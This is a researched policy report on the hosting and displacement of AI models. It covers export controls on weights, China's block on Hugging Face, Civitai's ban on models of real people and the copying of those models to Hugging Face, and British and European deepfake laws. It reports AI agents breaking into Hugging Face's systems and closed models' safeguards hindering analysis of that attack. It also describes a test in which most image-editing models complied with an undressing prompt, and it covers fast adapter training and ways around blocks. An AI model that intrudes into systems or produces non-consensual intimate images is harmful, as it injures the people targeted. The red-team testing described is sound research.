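EFF relies heavily on *Bernstein*, but the precedent is weaker than EFF suggests. An appeals court upheld Judge Patel's ruling in 1999, then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the rules changed before they did. Weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read code to learn how something works, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. One could reply that researchers do study weights and exchange ideas by sharing them. Even if a court accepted that, the government could still restrict publication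 if it had a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act. It would have a better chance of meeting that test with a model that helped people make biological weapons than it had with Bernstein's program.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Commerce Department tried to control weights directly in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By default, officials would grant licences to companies from a group of allied countries and refuse them to most others, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

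The rule did not cover published weights, because the bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to smuggle a model worse than one they could download. Models derived from published weights were exempt too, unless the developer had trained them a great deal further.

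Suppose a company had trained the world's strongest model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the rule, it could need a licence to copy the weights to a data centre in India if it kept them private. It would need no licence to post them on Hugging Face, where anyone in India could download them. The rule therefore put its burden on companies that kept their weights secret, though few would release such a model just to avoid applying for a licence.

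Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives May 15, 2025, as the date when companies had to start complying. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, so there is no evidence of how the rule would have affected releases. The exception for published software and technology is still in the regulations. Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would target the laboratory instead of its files.

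### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

A host that objects to American law could try to move abroad. The best-known such move involved RISC-V, a free public specification for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Researchers at Berkeley began it in 2010, and an American foundation later took charge of it. In November 2019, six months after Washington put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, the foundation said it would move to Switzerland because foreign members feared political disruption. It completed the move in 2020.

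The RISC-V specification was already public and so mostly outside export control. The move was more useful for the foundation's other work, such as admitting members and holding votes. American members were still subject to American law, and in 2023 members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V. Nobody appears to have measured whether the move affected how many companies use the design, and Chinese firms had other reasons to adopt it.

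A hosting platform would get less from such a move. Imagine one that registers in Zurich but keeps its engineers in New York, its files with an American cloud company and most of its paying customers in the United States. Each of these would still give Washington a way to act:

| What stays in the United States | What Washington could do |
|---|---|
| Staff | Forbid them to work on services for a sanctioned user |
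| Servers | Order the cloud company to stop storing or sending certain files |
| Customers | Forbid them to pay the platform |

Some American rules also apply to things made abroad. The 2025 rule would have covered certain closed weights that foreign companies produced with American chip technology, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A developer that moved its office to Zurich and trained its next closed model there on Nvidia chips could still have needed a licence.

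Registering in Switzerland would help somewhat, because many American sanctions bind American companies and people. A Swiss company could legally serve an Iranian user if its own staff in Switzerland did the work on servers outside the United States. It would have to keep American employees and suppliers out of that part of the business, and the American government could still threaten to sanction the company itself. An American company such as Hugging Face would have to build a second platform abroad as well as change its registration.

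## China's block on Hugging Face and its own hosting platforms

China's government cannot order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete a file, but in 2023 it stopped Chinese internet carriers from connecting to the site. Every file stayed online for the rest of the world, and Chinese laboratories kept uploading new ones.

### The block of 2023

Users in China complained on Hugging Face's forum about connection problems as early as May 2023 (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*). On September 12, Xu noticed that the whole site was unreachable (*China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI*). The company confirmed the block on October 20, and a spokesperson told Matsakis there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now."

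China's block on Hugging Face may have started well before September. Rest of World (2024) used data from GFWeb, a platform that tracks which web addresses China blocks, and found that the block began months before the company reported any problem. That fits the complaints from May.

Chinese officials seem never to have given a reason for the block. Matsakis suggests that the cause was rules that took effect in August 2023 and required companies to register their AI services and follow existing content restrictions. If the trouble in May was already the block, those rules came too late to have caused it. Another possible reason is that Hugging Face let visitors try chatbots in the browser, since China had blocked ChatGPT and dozens of other chatbot sites in March. But those demos run at a separate address, and users in a forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, recall that it could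 still be reached long after the main site was blocked. Their recollections are weak evidence that the chatbots were not the main concern.

Hugging Face had been trying to win Chinese users. L-Squared's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* lists an account on the messaging service WeChat, a Chinese-language blog written by volunteers, and a head of China operations. A few weeks after confirming the block, the company removed AI models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that the company still hosted similar models of then-President Joe Biden. Nothing public shows that Beijing asked for the removal, and the block remained in place afterward.

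### Mirrors and ModelScope

People with a VPN could still open Hugging Face. Most programmers only needed the files, which they could download by setting `HF_ENDPOINT` to the address of hf-mirror, a volunteer project, and running the same code as before.

Some developers require users to apply for access before downloading a model. The mirror doesn't handle logins, so a user in China has to reach Hugging Face once, get approval, and copy an access code into the download command. A more important limit is that the mirror can only pass on files that Hugging Face still has, apart from any copies it has kept. It therefore helps users get around a Chinese block, but would be little help if the American government ordered Hugging Face to delete a model.

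ModelScope doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps its own copies on its own servers and developers upload to it separately. Alibaba launched it with a committee of the China Computer Federation in November 2022, about ten months before Xu noticed the block. Common tools also work with ModelScope, and in vLLM, for example, one setting makes it the default source. Smaller Chinese hosts include Gitee AI, WiseModel and Baidu's AI Studio.

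Alibaba said in mid-2025 that ModelScope had more than 70,000 models and 16 million users, up from 1 million users in April 2023. These figures are self-reported and more than a year old. Much of the user growth probably came from the general boom in Chinese AI, so it doesn't measure how many people joined because of the block. ModelScope had about 4% as many models as the 1.86 million in the 2025 study of Hugging Face. But 200 models account for about half of Hugging Face's downloads, so a site with 70,000 can hold nearly everything that most people look for.

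### Publishing on both sides of the block

Chinese laboratories now usually upload a new model to both Hugging Face, for foreign users, and ModelScope, for users at home. The block stops ordinary residents from opening Hugging Face, but a company can legally lease an international line or have staff abroad upload the model. Beijing has tolerated this, and the laboratories have benefited greatly. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts Chinese models at 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year.

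In 2023 some people expected the block to do serious damage. One user on the question-and-answer site Zhihu wrote that it was "strangling our own competitiveness", in a thread that later disappeared. Xu saw the block as one reason China might stay behind in generative AI for good. By July 2026, according to Uren, the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models, which were Chinese, only four to seven months behind the best closed models. This is evidence about well-funded laboratories, which had several ways around the block. It doesn't show much about how the block affected, for example, a student at a provincial university who had never heard of the mirror.

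Displacement was probably still very high, but the conditions were unusually favorable. A domestic substitute was already running, with a rich company paying for the storage. The users were mostly programmers. The government didn't object to their having the files, so nobody tried to shut down the mirrors. The originals also stayed online for the mirrors to copy. If Washington made Hugging Face drop Chinese models, a well-funded substitute would already be running, but the originals would not stay online. Many of the users would also be less technical, so the Chinese case is closer to an upper limit on displacement than to a typical value.

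### Could ModelScope serve foreign users?

ModelScope would be a workable substitute source for the base models. It has an English interface, the big laboratories' model cards are usually in English, and visitors can download public files without an account. Registration matters more for people who want to upload, because Chinese law requires hosts to verify the identity of users who post.

Downloading the largest files from China could be slow. At 50 Mbit/s, Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take nearly three days. But few people would have to download it from there, because one company in Frankfurt could fetch the model once and offer it to everyone in Europe. ModelScope could therefore supply foreign users without serving most of them directly.

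Trust is a harder problem because a Chinese platform, rather than Hugging Face, would see who downloads each model. A bank that is happy to run Qwen on its own servers may not want a Chinese company to know which models it is testing. Users can check hashes to confirm that a copy is unaltered, whichever platform it comes from. Hashes can't show whether the laboratory that made the model is trustworthy, but that concern is the same on Hugging Face.

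The biggest loss would be the derivatives. Just Security counts more than 200,000 for Qwen alone, many of them made by people outside China who have little reason to upload to ModelScope. Chinese content law would also keep some of them out. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. A host in China would take a serious legal risk by carrying such a model. Foreign users who moved to ModelScope to get around American restrictions on Chinese models would face Chinese restrictions on what anyone may do with those models.

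They would also depend on Beijing's permission. In July 2026, *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) whether to limit foreign downloads of the companies' model weights.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that companies publish weights partly to contribute to research and partly to gain acceptance abroad. He said it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use Z.ai's models. A foreign company that would never send confidential data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to Uren, its staff used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on their own hardware because the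 safeguards on closed American models hindered their analysis of the attack.

Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Qwen as a way to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in infrastructure spending. Moonshot's revenue from its API, the paid connection through which other companies' programs use its models, has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3.

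These motives could fade, which is consistent with Li's "right now". A company publishes weights to become known and trusted. Once it has customers, free copies of its best model compete with its paid service. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that by April 2026 Alibaba had kept its top model closed, apparently for business reasons.

### Why the state might stop them

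The Chinese government has its own reasons to favor open release. It presents AI as a public good for all countries, and free models support that message. Sharma compares them with the cheap telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to developing countries. On this view, open weights give China influence because a government can keep a downloaded model forever but must go back to the supplier for a better version.

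Chinese officials also worry about misuse. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and use it against Chinese targets as easily as American ones. Officials also see the best models as a strategic asset, and the Financial Times reported that regulators wanted to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups.

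A third possible reason is leverage. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply without actually doing so. There is a precedent from 2020, when China added algorithms to its export-control list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The leverage is limited for now because most foreign users could still switch. Sharma calls a ministry a shopper if it can retrain on an American model next quarter, and even a threat might prompt such a customer to leave.

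### The draft of October 2026

The commerce ministry and the companies began their talks in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, retelling a Reuters report, adds that officials suggested making it a national security offence to steal or leak a company's AI system.

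On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be prohibited, including models trained on what China classes as "core data", and 17 would need a licence. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that a large model's core technology, including its weights, could be controlled if the developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it meets a test for being among the world's leaders.

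The Straits Times reads the draft more narrowly than the law firm does, and applies the parameter limit only to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the limit on the law firm's reading, whatever Moonshot trained it on. The law firm treats important data as a separate item with its own exceptions. One exception covers models for which important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided the developer met several other conditions.

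The figure of 10²⁶ operations is the same as in the American rule of January 2025, but the two governments treat publication differently. The American rule left published weights alone, while the Chinese draft treats a new open release as an export and then promises to approve it automatically. The ministry's answers to reporters, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces, distinguish several cases:

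| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export, needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, but gets an automatic licence |
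| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The licences are still only a proposal, but since October 16 companies have already had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Exporting includes licensing weights for use abroad. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases. These two quick approvals are weak evidence that the system lets models through, because state media would have had little reason to publicise a refusal.

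The public could comment until November 15. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, warned on November 20 that it was still unsettled which technologies the controls would cover and which activities companies had to register. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

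### What companies have done since

On November 16 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters, which is over the draft's limit. Alibaba promised smaller versions soon, according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* (The Straits Times).

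Business reasons probably explain at least part of Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba sells access to the model at $1.50 per million input tokens, and such sales are outside the proposed controls. The draft may not have influenced the decision, although Stan describes earlier Qwen flagships as open. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed by April, before the ministry's talks began, and the draft would have automatically licensed an open release.

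Other companies changed the models they released. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both releases came after the draft, which would prohibit exports of some AI tools for attacking critical systems. Z.ai, however, had carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Companies may have been worried about hacking anyway, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has said publicly that models will soon be able to do real harm. Either the draft or the companies' own caution could have led to these changes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

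### A limit before release

A Chinese limit would apply before a model is published, whereas a removal from Hugging Face comes afterward, when people already have copies. Suppose 1,000 people would use a new model. In the first section's example, the platform has 80% of the use, and 60% of those who lose access find the model elsewhere. At those rates, 680 people would still use the model after Hugging Face deleted it. If the laboratory never published it, none of the 1,000 would have the weights unless someone leaked them.

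Deleting an already released model from Hugging Face would still cut its use by 32%, while a Chinese export limit would have no effect at first. Existing users would lose out later, as the model aged and no successor arrived. How much they lost would depend on the alternatives. Transpacifica wrote in July that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models. That is a slight overstatement, given the Korean Solar Open 2, but a user who wanted the very best open model would have had few other options.

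Releasing a model's weights only within China would hardly work. ModelScope could refuse foreign visitors, but one person in China with a VPN could upload the file to a foreign site, and it would then spread like any other open model. To keep a model in the country, Beijing would have to stop the laboratory from publishing it, which would also deny it to Chinese developers. This gives officials a strong reason to use the power sparingly, perhaps only on models with dangerous hacking abilities.

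Laboratories could also try to leave China, though this would be far harder than changing a download address because they would have to move researchers, computers and unpublished weights while the government watches for such moves. Chinese authorities have already investigated Manus and several other AI start-ups for possible export-control violations as part of their scrutiny of companies that relocate abroad, according to Outlook India.

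## Civitai's ban on models of real people, and where the models went

In May 2025 Civitai, an American website for sharing image-generating models, banned every model that imitated a real person. The pressure came mainly from payment companies, which did not want to handle money for a site that helped people make fake nudes. No government had ordered the ban. Volunteers copied thousands of the banned files to Hugging Face. Two researchers had a list of what Civitai deleted, so they could look for the copies.

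### Add-ons that imitate a person

Civitai opened in November 2022 and raised $5.1 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that the site had 231,252 models in January 2025. Only 9,948 of them could make images on their own. The rest were add-on files called adapters. An adapter for an actress, for example, makes a general image model draw her face and body.

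Most of these adapters are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations). Training a LoRA adjusts only a small set of extra parameters and leaves the base model's unchanged, so it takes little memory. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, cites tutorials that promise a result in 15 minutes from about 20 photographs, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

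For a time, Civitai encouraged people to make models of real people. In 2023 it let users post "bounties", which offered Buzz, a virtual currency that users buy with real money, for the best model of a chosen style or person. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a private person with no significant online presence.

The Oxford researchers collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models with a total of 14,908,183 downloads, an average of about 433 each. Wagner and Cetinic counted a similar number, 33,804, using a different label that marks a model as depicting a "person of interest".

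Hawkins and colleagues then took 15,349 versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with very few downloads. They read each name and description and judged whether the model imitated a real person. About 2,080 did, and 96% of those imitated women. The share is probably similar outside this smaller sample, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai also imitated women.

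### What the payment companies wanted

A website that accepts cards needs a payment processor, a company that passes charges on to the card networks and banks. The processor doesn't need a court order or a new law to drop a customer it considers too risky. Civitai sold Buzz and memberships by card.

Civitai made its first concessions in April 2025, when it banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and no longer let creators earn money from them.

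Even so, Civitai announced in May that card payments would stop on May 23. Civitai (2025) blamed payment companies that treat AI image sites as high risk, especially sites that allow adult content, "even when it's legal and moderated". It offered cryptocurrency and American bank transfers instead.

Civitai banned models of real people a day before the payment cutoff. Its *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, covers any model or image based on a real person, however innocent, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looks like Harrison Ford. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. The old processor was already leaving, so the ban was meant to win a new one.

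Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. Neither seems to have required the deletions. The American law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The European law, as Hawkins and colleagues describe it, requires AI companies to mark synthetic media. Both concern the images more than the tools that make them. The demand from payment companies better explains a ban that covered Indiana Jones and had a deadline of a few days.

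The banned models earned very little. Hawkins and colleagues found that users had tipped the models' creators almost 1.5 million Buzz in total, worth roughly $1,500. The payment companies had leverage because Civitai took card payments for the rest of the site through the same account. This kind of pressure works on a business that sells something else alongside the free files, but it would do little to a volunteer who pays for a server and charges nobody.

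After losing its card payments, Civitai announced in October that Civitai Green, a version of the site without adult content, would become a separate platform that accepted credit cards (Civitai, 2025). The main site kept its adult content.

### The block on British visitors

At 11:59 pm UTC on July 24, 2025, Civitai stopped serving visitors from the United Kingdom. It blamed the Online Safety Act, a British law that also covers foreign platforms. The forum post *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository* reproduces the notice shown to British visitors. Civitai objected to biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for its staff, and concluded that it could not feasibly comply.

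Civitai itself blocked visitors from the UK. Shakes Fist (2025), in *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, wrongly attributed the block to the UK. Unlike Hugging Face in China, Civitai could restore access whenever it decided that the British market was worth the cost of compliance.

The block barely affected the models of real people, because Civitai had banned them two months earlier. It mostly affected British users who wanted something else, such as an adapter for drawing in a comic-book style. They could get around the block with a VPN, but there seem to be no figures on how many did, or how many went to another site.

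### How volunteers moved the files

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted in May that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI porn, "at least temporarily". By then, Civitai's users were already copying the models. They had started to organise on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when the payment companies' demands became known, and sped up once Civitai announced the ban. Civitai had also promised uploaders that they could still access their own files for a short period.

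In July 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that many of the files had moved to Hugging Face. Hundreds of people in a Discord channel were still finding deleted models and uploading them there, and some shared a program that did this in batches.

The uploaders hid what the files were for by giving them names such as "LORA" or "Test model" on Hugging Face, so searching there for a celebrity's name would not find them. To make the models findable, the volunteers had built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's name, its old Civitai address or its hash and get a page with sample images and links to the copies on Hugging Face.

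The count of copies relies on a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their hashes, which Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. The reporter looked up the hashes on the volunteers' site. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. The 50,000 figure is plausible, since Hawkins and colleagues found about 34,000 such models at the end of 2024, when users were adding almost 2,400 a month. At that rate, there would have been about 46,000 by late May.

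Roughly one deleted file in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The share may have grown since, because the volunteers had not finished.

### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The following week, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the models were still up. Transformer sent the company a list of model addresses. By July 24 Hugging Face had removed only some of those models and had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the material. Its head of communications said the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report anything they found.

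At least one of these models was on Hugging Face well before Civitai announced its ban. Transformer's worst example, a model for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, had been there for almost five months, so someone must have uploaded it around the end of winter.

Hugging Face's rules were also less clear than Civitai's new ones. They forbade sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had read an earlier version as forbidding any content published without the consent of the people it represents. On either reading, a moderator has little evidence to judge whether a page called "Test model", with no description or pictures, breaks the rules.

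Hugging Face could have avoided this problem by comparing the researchers' list with the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of its own files. This would have found every exact copy, whatever its name. An uploader can defeat the check by changing a single byte, but then anyone who searches the volunteers' site by the original hash won't find the file either. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of harmful image models on eight platforms, recommends that platforms share such hashes with each other. It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face tried matching hashes.

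Transformer checked Hugging Face again in June 2026. Most of the uploaders it had identified a year earlier still had accounts, but some or all of their models were gone, as was the model of the teenage-looking actress. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* also reported that one user had more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of prominent political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge, and that the site still hosted tools for imitating well-known entertainers.

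This is good evidence that Hugging Face's moderation was weak, but poor evidence that models moved there from Civitai. Transformer does not trace the political models to Civitai, and someone may have made them after the ban, which would take a few photographs and 15 minutes.

### Other destinations

Some users tried Tensor.Art, another site for image models, which had a feature for importing models from Civitai. In July 2025 it also restricted models of real people. Its announcement, quoted by 404 Media (2025), called the decision temporary and cited "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities." Many platforms depend on the same few card networks, so payment companies can put pressure on the sites that displaced models move to, which one country's regulator often can't do.

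Wang and colleagues also examined an archive site that lists models from other platforms and links to copies, many of them on Hugging Face. By the end of May 2026, the site still gave access to 997 harmful models that their original platform had removed, and all 997 came from Civitai. In their abstract, they describe these as 11.99% of all the harmful models in the study, but they are 11.99% of the 8,318 on the archive site and about 4% of all 23,947. Only 935 of the 23,947 involve imitating real people.

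The study also describes a "mass migration" to the archive site on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Despite that wording, model makers kept uploading to Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May. All of the archive's listings come from other platforms, so a single large import may explain the April 24 spike.

People can use some of the models without downloading the files. Wang and colleagues found two inference providers selling access to 3,930 of the models, including 151 of real people. The providers do not publish how much anyone uses these models.

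### Files that survive, files that people find, files that people use

Reports on the ban often move from the survival of the files to the continued use of them. These are different things. A file can survive on Hugging Face under a meaningless name and have no visitors. The evidence covers survival much better than use:

| | What researchers and reporters measured | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
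| Files that survive | Over 5,000 copies on Hugging Face in July 2025 | Copies on private computers and in closed chat groups |
| Files that are easy to find | How many pages lack a description, and what certain search words bring up | How many people know of the volunteers' search site |
| Files that people use | Downloads before the ban | Downloads of the copies, and images made with them |

Evidence on how easily people can find the files is mixed. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files of harmful models to 942 Hugging Face repositories. About 80% had no description or an empty one, which hides the files from moderators and casual visitors. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that search words such as "undress", "teen" and "realistic" returned more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Many of those could be harmless, since "realistic" describes any model that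 imitates photographs, and the search would have missed a copy called "LORA".

The best figures on use predate the ban. In the Oxford sample, models of real people on Hugging Face had 77,912 downloads a month at the end of 2024. A comparable figure for the end of 2025 would show whether Civitai's users had moved to Hugging Face, but no one seems to have published one.

### How far use may have fallen

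The formula from the first section, *s* × *r* × (1 − *d*), can still give a rough estimate, but only for new downloads, because the ban did not affect files already on people's computers. Wagner and Cetinic point out that people can keep using those files or share them privately.

Civitai's share, *s*, was probably about two-thirds. The Flux models are the best guide because Black Forest Labs had only released Flux in August 2024. By the end of the year, Flux models of real people had 721,705 downloads on Civitai, or about 144,000 a month, compared with 75,632 a month on Hugging Face. That gives Civitai 66% of the two sites' total. Flux was still growing, so Civitai's latest month was probably above its average, which would raise the share, but counting other websites would lower it.

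If Civitai removed everything, *r* is 1. The remaining value to estimate is *d*, the share of the removed use that continued elsewhere. If the copies on Hugging Face were a representative tenth of the deleted models, and everyone who wanted one of those copies found it, then *d* is 0.1 and new downloads fell by 60%.

The volunteers may instead have saved the most popular models first. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models had 9.6% of all downloads. If downloads by rank follow a power law that fits this figure (a few models are very popular and most get few downloads), the top tenth of models had about 40% of downloads. Setting *d* to 0.4 gives a 40% fall in new downloads.

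The actual fall could be outside this range. It would be larger if many people never heard of the volunteers' search site, and smaller if many turned to other websites or trained their own adapters. The fall would be only 10% if 85% of the removed use had continued somewhere. People determined enough to join a Discord group might have continued, but those who used to type a name into Civitai's search box are less likely to have done so.

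A fall in downloads does not necessarily mean fewer fake images. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing such images, shut down on May 5, 2025, when a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked three other websites until the end of September. They used activity in the sections for ordinary pornography to estimate how much activity the sections for fakes would have had without the shutdown. On all three sites, actual activity in the sections for fakes stayed at or above the estimate.

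Civitai's ban came during those months, so a severe shortage of tools might have reduced the number of posts. Posts did not decline, but the study was not designed to test for such an effect. People arriving from MrDeepfakes could have hidden a decline, and on one of the sites the rise in posts began before the shutdown. Users also had the adapters from almost 15 million earlier downloads, and one adapter can make any number of images.

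## British and European rules for hosts of deepfake tools

No law seems to have required Civitai to delete its models of real people, but Britain and the European Union have since passed laws against deepfake tools. Supplying a tool for making fake nudes has been a crime in England and Wales since June 29, 2026, and an EU ban applies from December 2, 2026. Lawmakers aimed both laws mainly at people who make or offer such tools. A host's duties depend largely on what it knows and on whether it only stores the tools or also runs them.

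### Stored files and hosted applications

Hugging Face both stores model files and runs applications. A stored file, such as an adapter that imitates an actress, does nothing until someone loads it into an image model. A Space is an application that a user builds and Hugging Face runs on its own machines. A visitor can upload a photo, type an instruction and get the result in the browser. Unlike someone making an adapter, the visitor needs only one photo of the person.

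The 2025 investigations of Hugging Face examined stored files. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Spaces instead. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and used a language model to analyze the source code of those that produce images or video. Of these, only 3% had code to check the output for explicit content, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

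A safeguard inside the model would not show up in a Space's code, so the researchers also tested the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman and the prompt "Same pose, same face, but topless". Seven of the nine models complied, even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards.

To learn what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what visitors submitted for a week. The Spaces returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, and a second AI model sorted them:

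| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not advertised their own Space as sexual. The figure could also be too high, since someone whose request failed might have reworded it and tried again, and each attempt counted as a new submission. To protect privacy, the researchers logged no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't tell how many people were involved. People who want fake nudes may also try an unknown Space because better-known services refuse, whereas people who want to remove a background have plenty of other tools. It is unclear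 how many of the pictures showed real people.

Even so, most of the people in the pictures submitted to the test Spaces were unknown, whereas the adapters on Civitai mostly imitated celebrities. A ban like Civitai's would not protect the unknown people.

An August 5 update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' project web page, describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space, an application hosted on Hugging Face, can produce such images. AI Forensics ran the prototype and found Spaces that could. The update gives no error rate, but a working prototype makes it harder for a host to argue that checking its applications is impossible.

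### The British offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating fake intimate images of a person. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence covers model adapters as well as applications. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone was supplying the thing for that use.

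Some files on Hugging Face would probably meet this test easily. According to Transformer, the file names of adapters it found for political figures show that they work with BigLust, a model used mainly for pornography. An adapter called "Test model" with an empty page is a harder case. A general image model is harder still, and its developer has a defence if the developer took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the model to make such images without consent.

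Under a separate clause, a platform that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and if it promptly removes the file or disables access once it knows. The Act doesn't define "promptly". The clause doesn't require hosts to search for such files, so a host that never searches runs less risk under it than one that finds a file and is slow to remove it.

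Reports from outsiders therefore matter more now. Transformer emailed Hugging Face lists of links in 2025 and June 2026, before the offence took effect. A similar email now could end the company's protection for every file listed.

The protection is weaker for Spaces. It covers "storing information provided by a user", and running an application that turns a photo into a nude is more than storage. No court seems to have ruled on this. If a court ruled that the protection didn't cover Spaces, Hugging Face would probably have to show that it had taken all reasonable steps. That would be hard if 97% of popular Spaces had no check on their output and an outside group had built a detector.

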